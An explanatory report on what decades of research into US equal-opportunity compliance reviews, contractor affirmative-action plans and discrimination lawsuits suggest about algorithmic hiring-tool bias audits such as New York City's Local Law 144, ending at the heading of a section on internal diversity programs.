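# What equal-opportunity compliance auditing predicts for algorithmic bias audit laws

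## The basics of equal-opportunity enforcement and bias audits

Equal-opportunity enforcement holds employers to laws against discrimination in hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. In the United States it took its modern form in the 1960s and has relied mainly on legal claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and government inspections of federal contractors. Bias audits are much newer. An auditor calculates whether a piece of hiring software, such as a program that scores résumés, passes applicants of one sex or race at a lower rate than others. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the first real test of the idea.

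Equal-opportunity enforcement and bias audits both rest on the premise that employers will treat people more fairly if someone examines their numbers by group. Sociologists and economists have studied for decades when this holds for inspections and lawsuits. Bias audits are only a few years old, so that research is the closest thing to evidence on their likely effects.

### Title VII and the EEOC

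Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. MTAS's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act*, a guide for Tennessee towns, quotes its two core clauses in full. The first bars an employer from refusing to hire people, firing them or giving them worse pay or conditions because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The second bars limiting or segregating people, for the same reasons, in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities. The second clause became very important because a practice can have that effect without anyone intending it.

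Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce Title VII. The president appoints its five members, from both parties, and the Senate confirms them. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, says that the final bill left out the enforcement powers in the original draft, and that the commission at first declined to take up sex discrimination. Congress did not give it the power to sue until 1972. *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021), a review of some forty years of research, reports that discrimination suits rose from a few hundred a year before that change to 5,000 a year by 1980.

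To use Title VII, a worker first files a charge with the EEOC. The commission tries to broker a settlement. If that fails, it gives the worker permission to sue or brings the case itself. Few people file. Dobbin and Kalev cite an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of full-time Black workers who say they have experienced discrimination on the job ever file a charge. Some workers don't file because they do not know their rights or cannot pay a lawyer, and others fear retaliation.

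### The contractor program

Presidents have also used the federal government's purchasing power to set conditions for its contractors. John F. Kennedy's Executive Order 10925, of 1961, required firms with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end race discrimination. Lyndon Johnson's Executive Order 11246, of September 1965, was the program's legal basis until President Trump revoked it in 2025. The Labor Department ran the program through an agency that became known as the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP).

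Contractors had to audit their own workforces and write an affirmative action plan every year. The plan set out how the firm would ensure it considered qualified women and minority candidates for jobs at every level. OFCCP officials then inspected some of the firms in compliance reviews. If a plan was deficient or the firm was not carrying it out, officials tried to negotiate a fix, which could include new personnel practices and back pay. If negotiation failed, the government could bar the firm from federal contracts. It rarely did so, though Dobbin and Kalev note that reviews still frightened corporate compliance officers.

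A compliance review differs from a lawsuit first in what triggers it. If an engineering firm employs many women and promotes almost none, usually nothing happens under Title VII until one of them decides she has suffered discrimination and is willing to say so. The dispute then tends to focus on her individual case, including whether she was qualified, who got the job, and what reason the manager gave. An OFCCP official needed no complainant and could examine the firm's promotion procedures and job figures as a whole, then ask for changes that would apply to everyone from then on. However, reviews reached only firms with federal contracts, while Title VII covers most employers of significant size.

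### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Courts recognize two kinds of discrimination under Title VII. One, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination. Employers seldom admit to it, so courts let a plaintiff use circumstantial evidence. She usually starts by showing that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified for the job and did not get it, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her. She can still win by proving that the reason is a pretext.

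A disparate impact claim does not require intent to discriminate. The plaintiff shows that a practice, even one that is neutral on its face, produces a disproportionate difference in selection rates between groups. The employer can answer that the practice has a business justification. The plaintiff can then reply that another practice would have served the employer's purpose with less discriminatory effect.

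The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, introduced aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect. The tests covered academic skills that ordinary power plant jobs did not require, and Black workers, who had gone to the state's inferior segregated schools, failed them at high rates. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. It is the more important doctrine for hiring software because a program can screen out a group without anyone at the company intending to. In technical assistance on algorithmic tools, the EEOC took the position that Title VII covers all of an employer's employment practices.

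Measuring disparate impact takes two calculations. The first is each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage of hiring. The second is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance to an interview. The selection rates are 50 percent for men and 40 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

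Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced, the ratio would be 0.78, a sign of disparate impact at the interview stage.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted on August 25, 1978, according to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies it to any race, sex or ethnic group. The rule is guidance, not law, and courts generally give it weight but need not follow it. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may be able to justify the practice, and one with a ratio of 0.85 may lose in court. OFCCP used the same ratio in its reviews. It also told contractors that a test seller's claim that a product was "validated" or "EEO compliant"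 was not evidence that the test was valid. The ratio has weaknesses as a measure, which matter more once a law is built around it.

Federal support for all this is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The opinion would also presume that selection procedures are job-related, which would relieve employers of much of what they now have to show. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years applied both doctrines without finding a conflict with equal protection. The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported a projected effective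 date of January 2027. Rescission would not remove disparate impact from the statute or affect New York City's audits, because the city's own law and rules require employers' impact ratios to be calculated.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling or similar techniques and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains its requirements in an FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, have a material financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. At a minimum, the auditor must calculate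 selection rates (or scoring rates, for tools that give scores) and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, have their own figures. The employer must publish a summary with these numbers and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

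Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists three grounds for public complaints: a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice. The department refers complaints that the tool itself discriminates to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The vendor, the company that sells the tool, may arrange an audit but has no duty to. The responsibility stays with the deployer, the employer or agency that uses the tool.

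### How researchers tell whether enforcement worked

Much of what is known about equal-opportunity enforcement comes from the EEO-1 report, which private employers with 100 or more employees have had to file every year since 1966. Certain smaller federal contractors also had to file. The report counts workers by job category, sex and race. In a proposal to abolish it, the EEOC (2026) says it designed the report for joint use with OFCCP. The original form had nine job categories and counted four minority groups; by the late 1970s employers had to report the race of every employee. In late 2005 the commission announced that it would subdivide the "officials and managers" category and would prefer employees' own statements of their race to the employer's visual guess. Anyone comparing the 1990s with the 2010s has to allow for both changes.

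Tens of thousands of employers file demographic data with the EEOC, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). If the EEOC goes through with its proposal to end the collection, the data will stop just when researchers might have used it to study bias audit laws.

Workplaces with active diversity programs employ more women and people of color, but a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the programs or the more diverse workforce came first. Researchers therefore follow the same workplaces over many years and compare what changes after an event, such as a compliance review, a lawsuit or a new policy, with what changes at similar workplaces without one. Suppose Black workers' share of skilled jobs rises from 6 to 9 percent at a group of factories that had a review, and from 6 to 8 percent over the same years at similar factories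 that did not. The estimated effect of the review is one percentage point, because the share rose by two points even without a review.

The statistical version of this is the fixed-effects model, which in its plainest form is:

share of jobs in workplace *i* in year *t* = constant for workplace *i* + constant for year *t* + β × (1 if the event has happened, 0 if not) + error

The workplace constant removes the effect of anything permanent about a factory, such as its location, and the year constant removes the effect of anything that hit every factory at once, such as a recession. β is the remaining average change after the event.

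Some firms may have adopted the policy because they were about to change anyway. Dobbin and Kalev describe two checks for this. Researchers can drop the firms that never adopted the policy, so that they compare adopters only with themselves and one another. They can also run a placebo test, pretending that each firm adopted the policy some years earlier than it did. If an effect appears at the false date, the firms were already changing before they adopted the policy.

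Studies in this literature usually report relative changes, which are easy to misread. If a group holds 2 percent of a firm's management jobs, a 10 percent increase raises its share to 2.2 percent.

A group's share of jobs is a useful outcome, but it measures discrimination only indirectly. The EEO-1 form counts a firm's employees, not its applicants or hiring decisions. A group's share can rise because the firm hired or promoted differently, lost fewer people, or gave existing jobs new titles. It can stay flat at a firm that treats every applicant fairly if few members of the group apply, and it can rise at a firm that still discriminates, but less than before. The EEOC now also objects that reporting these figures may encourage employers to discriminate in order to improve them. If some did, the extra hires would look like success in the data. Still, when the share rises at inspected workplaces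 but not at similar ones nearby, those firms have very probably changed how they recruit, promote or keep people, even if the figures can't show what changed.

A bias audit, by contrast, shows the auditor who got past one tool at one stage of hiring, but not who was hired. A tool's impact ratio could improve without any change in the makeup of the workforce.

### Four things called an audit

People in this field use "audit" for at least four activities, and much confusion comes from applying findings about one to another.

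| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Government officials | A firm's personnel practices and workforce figures | Required changes, back pay, in rare cases loss of contracts |
| Internal self-assessment | The employer's own staff | The firm's own figures and plans | Whatever management decides to do |
| Third-party audit | An outside auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | In New York, the selection rates and impact ratios of one tool | In New York, a published summary and no required change |
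| Matched-applicant test | Researchers or campaigners | How employers respond to applicants who differ only in race or sex | Published findings, sometimes a legal claim |

In a matched-applicant test, researchers typically send employers pairs of résumés that are alike except for a name that suggests the applicant's race, and count the replies. Because the applicants are equal by design, a gap in replies is direct evidence of unequal treatment, which job shares and impact ratios cannot provide. Dobbin and Kalev cite a 2017 analysis by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues that found no reduction in racial bias in hiring over 25 years. That analysis measured how much discrimination exists, not whether inspecting employers reduces it, though readers may confuse the two because matched-applicant tests and inspections are both called audits.

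Self-assessment can also be combined with government inspection. Contractors assessed themselves every year, knowing that an official might come and check. New York's employers hire an outside auditor, but no official is there to act on the ratios the auditor calculates.

The studies that Dobbin and Kalev review found that some kinds of equal-opportunity audit changed firms and others did not. The research is often summarized as showing that audits failed, which is understandable because the review is subtitled "What Went Wrong" and concludes that the civil rights revolution at work "has largely failed." In companies that set up task forces of senior managers, who go through the personnel data together and take solutions back to their own departments, the number of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American women in management later grew by at least 12 percent. In the 1960s and 1970s, when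 OFCCP examined employers closely and asked for changes, federal contractors desegregated faster than other firms, and those that went through a compliance review improved faster still for Black workers. After the Reagan administration cut back enforcement, the advantage disappeared. Contractors still had to audit themselves and write yearly plans, but from then on their workforces were less diverse than those of firms without federal contracts.

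## What government compliance reviews and lawsuits changed in firms

In the compliance reviews of the 1970s, an official chose a firm, examined its practices as well as its counts of workers by race and sex, told it what to change, and could punish it for refusing. Studies of these reviews measure the combined effect of all these steps.

### How a review worked

OFCCP could review any federal contractor. About 200,000 contractor workplaces came under its authority in 2016, according to *Strengthening Oversight Could Improve Federal Contractor Nondiscrimination Compliance* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many contractors were never reviewed. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, surveyed more than 800 workplaces and found that only 32 percent had ever had a review, although nearly half of the yearly records in their data came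 from contractors. The agency said it chose firms whose EEO-1 figures looked poor for their industry and local labor market. Jonathan Leonard, an economist whose 1980s studies are the main early evidence on the program, showed that it did not necessarily choose the firms with the greatest problems.

The agency then asked for the firm's affirmative action plan. OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), the rule that abolished these requirements, describes their final form. A contractor with 50 or more employees and a contract of at least $50,000 needed a written plan for each workplace and had 30 days to produce it on request. For each group of similar jobs, the plan compared the share of women and minorities in the firm with their "availability", an estimate of their share among the people the firm could hire or promote. Where the firm fell short, it had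 to set a placement goal at least equal to availability. If women were 10 percent of a firm's engineers and 18 percent of the engineers it could have hired, the goal was at least 18 percent. A 1971 order prohibited firms from using the goals as quotas.

In a full review, officials examined how the firm recruited, hired and promoted people, and compared its progress with the goals in its own plan. They could also choose a lighter review, such as reading the firm's records off site. If they found a violation, they sought a conciliation agreement, a settlement in which the firm promised new recruitment, hiring or promotion practices and sometimes back pay for a whole group of workers. The agencies that awarded the contracts did the reviews until 1978, when the Carter administration moved them all to OFCCP.

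A firm that would not settle could face a hearing before a Labor Department judge, who recommended a decision to the department's review board. The department could seek back pay, cancel the firm's contracts, publish its name or debar it from federal contracts. OFCCP could not sue, but it could refer a case to the Justice Department.

### Who held management jobs before and after

The best evidence on compliance reviews comes from a study by the sociologists Kalev and Dobbin, who also wrote the 2021 review *The Civil Rights Revolution at Work*. They examined whether compliance reviews and lawsuits had moved women and Black workers into management, and whether it mattered who was running the government at the time.

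In 2002, interviewers spoke to a representative, typically a human resources manager, at each of 833 workplaces in nine industries, from food manufacturing to health services. They asked whether and when the workplace had first had a compliance review or a discrimination lawsuit, and how many it had had since. Kalev and Dobbin matched the answers to the workplaces' EEO-1 reports, which left 814 usable workplaces and 18,474 yearly records between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 23 years per workplace. Their models included fixed effects for each workplace and year, and controlled for many factors that change over time, including workplace size, local unemployment, the makeup of the labor force, and the firm's personnel policies and diversity programs.

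The outcome is each group's log odds of holding a management job. If a group holds 15 percent of the jobs, its odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of 0.176. Researchers use this scale because some of the shares are tiny. In 1971 Black women held 0.4 percent of management jobs in the average workplace and white men held 82 percent, so a model of raw percentage points would have barely captured changes among Black women.

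A first review in the 1970s raised the log odds by 0.296 for white women, 0.162 for Black women and 0.249 for Black men, and lowered them by 0.145 for white men. A first review between 1981 and 1992 raised the log odds by 0.075 for white women and had no statistically significant effect for Black women or Black men. First reviews after 1992 had no statistically significant effect for any group.

To turn a coefficient back into a share of jobs, multiply the old odds by *e* raised to the coefficient, then convert the new odds into a share:

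new odds = old odds × e^β

new share = new odds ÷ (1 + new odds)

White women held 15 percent of management jobs in the median workplace, which is odds of 0.176. A 1970s review multiplied those odds by e^0.296, raising white women's share to about 19 percent. A 1980s review multiplied them by e^0.075, raising the share to 16 percent. Kalev and Dobbin print 18 percent for the 1970s reviews at one point, but their formula and the four-point gain they report a paragraph later both give 19. White women's share in the average workplace rose from 15 to 26 percent between 1971 and 2002, so four points from a single review is a large gain.

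The coefficients for Black managers are nearly as large, but they apply to much smaller shares of management jobs. Across all workplaces and years, Black men held 2.4 percent of these jobs and Black women 1.3 percent. A 1970s review would have raised those shares to about 3.1 and 1.5 percent, which is less than one additional manager from each group in a workplace with 100 managers.

To see whether the gains lasted, Kalev and Dobbin estimated the effect of each generation of reviews separately in each later period. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

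| First review | Group | Effect in 1971–80 | Effect in 1981–92 | Effect in 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | White women | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| 1970s | Black women | 0.103 (n.s.) | 0.173 | 0.262 |
| 1970s | Black men | 0.223 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| 1980s | White women | | 0.122 | 0.053 (n.s.) |
| 1980s | Black women | | −0.022 (n.s.) | −0.004 (n.s.) |
| 1980s | Black men | | 0.061 | 0.023 (n.s.) |
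| 1990s | White women | | | 0.045 (n.s.) |
| 1990s | Black women | | | 0.054 (n.s.) |
| 1990s | Black men | | | 0.011 (n.s.) |

About twenty years later, workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s were still ahead of where they would have been without that review. This estimate is separate from the effects of any later reviews. The gains from 1980s reviews were smaller initially and had faded by the 1990s.

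In the same models, which account for reviews and affirmative action plans, being a federal contractor made no measurable difference to white women or Black men in management, and the estimate for Black women was slightly negative. Writing a plan every year helped a little, even without a review. It raised the log odds of being in management by 0.050 for white women and 0.038 for Black men, about a sixth of the effect of a 1970s review. Seven percent of the covered employers never wrote a plan.

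### More reviews, fewer consequences

The 1980s are the most useful part of this history for understanding bias audits. After the Reagan administration tried and failed to revoke Executive Order 11246, it kept the audits but removed most of the enforcement that followed them.

Officials thought that detailed regulation led firms to focus on the regulator's criteria and lose sight of the goal. They wanted government to set broad aims and make firms' performance public, so that workers and customers would avoid firms that did badly. New York's law, which requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum, is based on much the same idea.

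OFCCP significantly increased the number of reviews while, according to Kalev and Dobbin's figures, cutting its staff by half from a high of 1,700 in 1978. The government debarred 13 contractors between fiscal years 1977 and 1980, but only four over the next five years. Back pay went to 4,336 people in 1980 and to 499 in 1986. The agency reached a conciliation agreement in 49 percent of the cases where it found a violation in 1980, and in 33 percent in 1985. Its new head also stopped targeting highly visible industries. Reviews typically became quicker and less intrusive, and firms were less likely to be ordered to change anything.

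The change came from an election, not from anything the firms had done, so it works as a natural experiment. The number of audits rose, but their effect on white women in management fell by about three-quarters, and their effect on Black managers became too small to distinguish from chance. The counting itself was therefore probably not what worked in the 1970s.

It is less clear which of the missing parts mattered. Kalev and Dobbin think it was the changes officials requested in how firms recruited and promoted people. For example, a firm that starts posting its openings internally keeps doing so after the official has left. Other survey research partly supports them. Employers that have faced a review are more likely to take steps to recruit women and minorities, and employers that use affirmative action in recruiting get more applications from both groups and train more of their staff.

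A second possible explanation is fear of punishment. Ronald Edwards, who surveyed companies about their reactions to OFCCP and the EEOC, found that the severity of punishment did more to make managers comply than the chance of getting caught. The 1980s raised the chance and cut the severity, so this theory also predicts that reviews became less effective. Firms reviewed in 1975 kept their gains after 1981, when they had much less to fear, which is evidence against fear being the full explanation. But those gains might have lasted because managers stay in their jobs for years and help choose the next ones. Kalev and Dobbin never observed the routines that they credit. Their model also controls for formal personnel policies and diversity programs, so if a review worked by making a firm adopt one of those, its effect is counted as the effect of the policy or program.

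Compliance reviews may have had more effect in the 1970s simply because firms had more discrimination to remove. By 1985 most large employers had dropped the crudest practices, so an equally strict review might have found less to fix. The Clinton administration pursued the worst offenders and debarred seven contractors in three years, yet first reviews from the 1990s show no effect. That could be because the easy gains had already been made or, as Kalev and Dobbin argue, because the agency still had only 835 staff in 1996.

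Later reviews still had some effect. Each additional review, regardless of decade, raised the log odds of Black women and Black men being in management by about 0.03, and that figure may include some of the effect of the 1980s and 1990s reviews.

### Weak points in the evidence on reviews

OFCCP did not assign reviews at random. It said it targeted firms with poor figures, and a firm whose share of Black managers has dropped unusually low tends to recover somewhat even without a review. If officials picked firms at their low point, the recovery would look like an effect of the review. Leonard's finding that the agency targeted poorly makes this less of a concern. Kalev and Dobbin ran a placebo test for changes before the event and found none, but the test they describe concerned lawsuits rather than reviews.

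The survey was also retrospective. Managers interviewed in 2002 had worked at their firms for eleven years on average and were asked about events up to three decades old. Of those who reported a review, 18 percent could not say when the first one had happened, and of those who reported a lawsuit, 32 percent could not. Kalev and Dobbin estimated the missing dates statistically. When they dropped those workplaces instead, their results got slightly stronger, which is reassuring about the dates but not about reviews that everyone had forgotten. A 1975 review that led to a new promotion system is more likely to have been recorded or remembered than one that led to nothing, and this would make the effects of early reviews look more lasting than they were.

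Kalev and Dobbin drew their sample from the 1999 EEO-1 reports, so a factory that was reviewed in 1974 and closed in 1990 could not be selected. The firms that lasted may have been better run than those that closed, and may have taken the reviews more seriously.

The 1970s result also rests on few workplaces. Only 4.5 percent of the yearly records, about 830, come from workplaces that had already had a first review in the 1970s. Each could supply between 20 and 30 records, which suggests there were roughly 30 to 40 such workplaces. And because the data begin in 1971, a workplace reviewed in 1974 has at most three years of earlier records to compare with the later ones.

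The outcome covers only management jobs, mostly lower-level ones, because the EEO-1 categories are too broad to show who rises further. Some economists have argued that employers in the 1970s gave existing jobs grander titles to improve their reports. Kalev and Dobbin got the same results after removing workplaces with suspiciously large jumps, and Leonard found no sign of relabeling in the EEO-1 data.

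These problems affect the size of the estimates more than their direction. Three older studies, two of them by Leonard, used other samples and did not depend on people's memories in 2002, and they found that reviews in the 1970s helped Black workers. Survey error also does not easily explain the difference between the decades, except for the part that comes from forgetting.

### Contractors and their hiring goals

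Leonard compared federal contractors with other employers from 1974 to 1980. At contractors, Black men's share of the workforce rose from 5.8 to 6.7 percent and Black women's from 3.0 to 4.5 percent. At other employers, Black men's share rose from 5.3 to 5.9 percent and Black women's from 4.7 to 5.9 percent. Each group's share grew about 0.3 percentage points more at contractors over the six years, a modest difference that applied to a very large number of workers. Six studies of the period found a difference in the same direction.

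Leonard estimated that between 1974 and 1980 compliance reviews increased Black men's employment by 7.9 percent and Black women's by 6.1 percent, beyond the effect of being a contractor. These are relative increases. Black men began at 5.8 percent of contractors' workers, so their gain was just under half a percentage point. Leonard found almost no gain for white women, while Kalev and Dobbin found that they gained as much as any other group. The two studies measured different things. Leonard's estimate for reviews mainly reflects who worked at these firms at all, and many white women already did.

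Leonard also compared the effects of conciliation agreements, show-cause hearings (in which a firm has to explain why the government should not punish it) and the hiring goals in firms' plans. Only the goals predicted growth in the employment of women and minorities. Firms that promised more Black hires did hire more than firms that promised fewer, but employers almost never met their goals. That shortfall is the best evidence against the common view that the goals worked as quotas, because employers who fear punishment for missing a quota usually fill it.

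This also fits poorly with the theory that reviews worked by changing routines, since officials wrote new routines into conciliation agreements. The theory could still hold if agreements went to firms that were resisting and so started out behind, or if a goal changed what managers did day to day without officials having to spell out how.

The contractor advantage disappeared in the early and mid-1980s, along with enforcement. The advantage seems to have partly returned. William Rodgers and William Spriggs estimated the contractor effect on African Americans' employment share at 0.83 percentage points in 1982 and 1.36 points in 1992.

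Fidan Ana Kurtulus used EEO-1 data from 1973 to 2003 to compare federal contractors with other firms. She found that Black and Native American workers' share of employment grew more at contractors, and that Black workers, Hispanic women and white women also moved further into high-paying skilled jobs there. Equal Rights Advocates' *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026) cites both results as proof that the program worked over three decades. According to *The importance of anti-discrimination enforcement* (Sanchez Cumming, 2021), the gains came especially in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the effect weakened substantially during Reagan's two terms.

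Conrad Miller, an economist at Berkeley, studied in 2017 how workplaces change when they enter and leave the program. Five years after a workplace becomes a contractor, the Black share of its employees is 0.8 percentage points higher on average. The share keeps rising even after the workplace stops being a contractor. Miller attributes this to employers investing in better ways of finding and screening applicants, which they have no reason to abandon afterward. About a fifth of the contractors in Kalev and Dobbin's sample left the program at some point, and they too saw no significant loss.

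Miller's result is probably the strongest support for the view that enforcement can permanently change how a firm hires, because it does not depend on a survey or a handful of early reviews. However, Miller's 0.8 points is the combined effect of writing plans, setting goals and facing possible inspection, all of which came with becoming a contractor, rather than of reviews alone. Kalev and Dobbin find that contractor status has no effect once the model includes reviews and plans, which suggests that the status itself was not the cause.

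### What lawsuits did

Lawsuits were far more common than reviews. Of the employers that Kalev and Dobbin surveyed, 66 percent had faced a Title VII suit. The median was six suits among employers that had been sued and two reviews among those that had been reviewed.

Each suit slightly raised the log odds of women and Black men being in management, by 0.015 for white women, 0.020 for Black women and 0.019 for Black men. Six suits would add about 0.12 for Black women, less than a single review added in the 1970s. The effect of suits changed little between administrations, as one would expect when judges serve for life.

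A firm's first lawsuit often had no benefit or did harm. First suits in the 1970s had no significant effect beyond that of the cumulative number of suits. First suits in the 1980s raised white women's log odds by 0.127 in that decade and 0.062 in the next. Black women and Black men saw no gain at first, and by the 1990s their log odds were lower by 0.074 and 0.122, respectively. Each suit added about 0.025 for Black men in the same model, so it took roughly five suits to offset their loss.

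Kalev and Dobbin conclude that a lawsuit deters discrimination for a while and that the threat wears off unless someone renews it. That is plausible, but their model cannot show it directly because it counts suits cumulatively. The count never falls, so an effect that faded after three years would look much like a smaller, lasting one.

Other research helps to explain why a first suit achieves so little. Lynn Perry Wooten and Erika Hayes James studied how employers responded to discrimination suits and found that many had faced several because they had not changed their practices. Leaders defended existing practices, treated the complaint as an isolated case and concentrated on winning the lawsuit. Sheryl Skaggs followed supermarkets from 1983 to 1998 and found that in court districts with progressive judges, stores that faced a suit later moved more women and Latinos into management, though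 not more African Americans. After a settlement or award, however, the share of women in management fell, possibly because of retaliation.

John Donohue and Peter Siegelman also point to a change in what people sue about. In the 1970s, suits were rare and effective. Later suits increasingly concerned firing, and an employer who fears a suit whenever it dismisses a Black worker has a reason not to hire one. Leonard's findings fit their account of the 1970s. Between 1966 and 1978, Black workers, and Black women most of all, advanced more in industries and states with more class actions per company.

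### Consent decrees and visible firms

In *Under the Radar*, Knight, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) try to explain why people who sue tend to describe stubborn employers in interviews, while statistical studies often find that workforces become more diverse after lawsuits. They thought firm size explained the difference, because the statistical studies had mostly looked at famous companies, while 99 percent of American firms have fewer than 1,000 employees.

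One study used EEO-1 reports from 1987 to 2012 to follow 87,051 workplaces at 632 firms that had lost lawsuits the EEOC brought between October 1997 and September 2006. It counted a firm as having lost if the plaintiffs got some relief. About 80 percent of the losses were consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge approves and may go on supervising. Another 16 percent were settlements out of court, and only about 3 percent were court judgments.

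On average, the share of Black, Hispanic and Asian American managers rose after a loss, and the share of white women did not change. But when Knight and colleagues split the firms into four groups by size, nearly all of the gain came from the largest group, firms with more than 18,000 employees. The two middle groups had no significant changes. In the smallest group, firms with about 700 employees or fewer, the share of white men rose, and the shares of Hispanic women, Black men and Asian American women fell.

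Even in the giant firms, the change was mostly at headquarters. Black women rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent of headquarters managers after a loss, and Hispanic men from 1.3 to 2.4 percent. In an average headquarters, with 416 managers, the number of Hispanic men rose from five to nine. At the same firms' other workplaces, Black women rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 percent of managers.

Knight and colleagues offer visibility as the explanation. Managers everywhere resent lawsuits as interference, but regulators, reporters, investors and activists watch large firms and focus on their headquarters. Investors do appear to notice lawsuits. The sociologists Elizabeth Hirsh and Youngjoo Cha examined 107 large listed companies and found that share prices dipped in response to discrimination suits. Analyses of prominent cases, including theirs, generally find gains in diversity after suits and their resolutions,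 sometimes also at other firms in the same industry.

Large firms differ from small ones in more than visibility, however. A company with 18,000 employees has lawyers, a personnel department and hundreds of management openings to fill each year. A firm of 300 may have none of these, so its response might be weaker even with national press coverage. The difference between headquarters and branches within the same firm is better evidence for the visibility explanation, though people at headquarters also write the policies.

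There is little evidence that consent decrees do more than out-of-court settlements, and the two had generally similar results. This is so even though a decree may come closer to a compliance review, because it can order a firm to change its practices and a judge can check. Among the 172 cases against the largest firms, 116 required money and 112 required policy changes, and most required both. At headquarters, gains were about the same whether or not the settlement required either. At other workplaces, only settlements with money or policy changes led to gains for people of color, and those gains were small. Only 48 cases required neither, so the comparison is rough.

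This study also doesn't compare the firms with any that the EEOC never sued. Its statistics come from firms that all lost at some point, but at different times. The EEOC takes about 0.2 percent of charges to court and chooses the ones it considers strong and likely to have a broad effect, so a typical private suit may well have less effect.

### The end of the contractor program

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, through Executive Order 14173, which also told OFCCP to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. Three days later, the acting labor secretary put the agency's remaining enforcement on hold. In July 2025, the department let the agency resume work on complaints from veterans and workers with disabilities, whom separate statutes protect, and closed every open compliance review, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips'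 *New OFCCP Directive Revives Disability and Veteran Enforcement* (2025). Constangy, another law firm, reported in *OFCCP closes all pending compliance reviews* that the agency also abandoned its November 2024 list of contractors to review next.

The regulations took longer to repeal. On August 21, 2026, the department published three final rules, which Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026) summarizes. One rescinded the regulations under the old order, effective October 26, 2026. The other two narrowed contractors' affirmative action duties toward people with disabilities and updated the thresholds for the veterans' rules.

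In explaining the rescission, OFCCP argued that the old regulations were legally vulnerable under both the Constitution and civil rights law. It objected that placement goals effectively required contractors to aim for a workforce that matched the estimated availability of women and minorities, with no corresponding duty to other groups. Leonard's finding that firms almost always missed their goals weakens the charge that the goals were disguised quotas. Some managers may still have given preference while trying to meet goals they missed, and data on job shares cannot distinguish such preference from the removal of a bias.

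The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) still exists, though the administration has tried more than once to close it. The 2026 budget plan proposed shutting it and giving its remaining duties to other agencies (Bloomberg Government, *DOL to Shut Down Contractor Watchdog, Transfer Remaining Powers*, 2025). Congress still gave it about $100 million through September 2026, close to its funding in earlier years (HR Unlimited, *OFCCP Is Fully Funded for 2026*). The 2027 plan again proposed defunding it and would move its disability and veterans' work to a new civil rights office in the Labor Department (Rubino, *President’s FY 2027 Budget Proposal Moves Enforcement of Section 503 & VEVRAA*, 2026).

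The funding has not brought back routine audits. In October 2026, a government watchdog found that OFCCP had no plans to restart them, even for the disability rules it still enforces (Newhouse 2026, *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules*). The contractor program had differed from Title VII mainly because officials could inspect a firm without a complaint. The remaining federal enforcement for contractors, as for other employers, now mostly depends on workers filing complaints.

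A later president could reissue the order, and another could revoke it again. Equal Rights Advocates therefore want Congress to write the contractor requirements into a statute. The executive order stayed in force throughout the 1980s while its enforcement declined, which suggests that a statute would protect the requirements better than their effect.

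## Which diversity programs inside firms worked

Besides responding to inspectors and plaintiffs, employers began setting up their own programs in the 1960s to move women and minorities into better jobs. Lawyers liked the programs because courts often accepted them as signs of good faith, and consultants drew up lists of "best practices". Until 2006 there was very little evidence on which programs changed who got the jobs.

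### Seven programs compared

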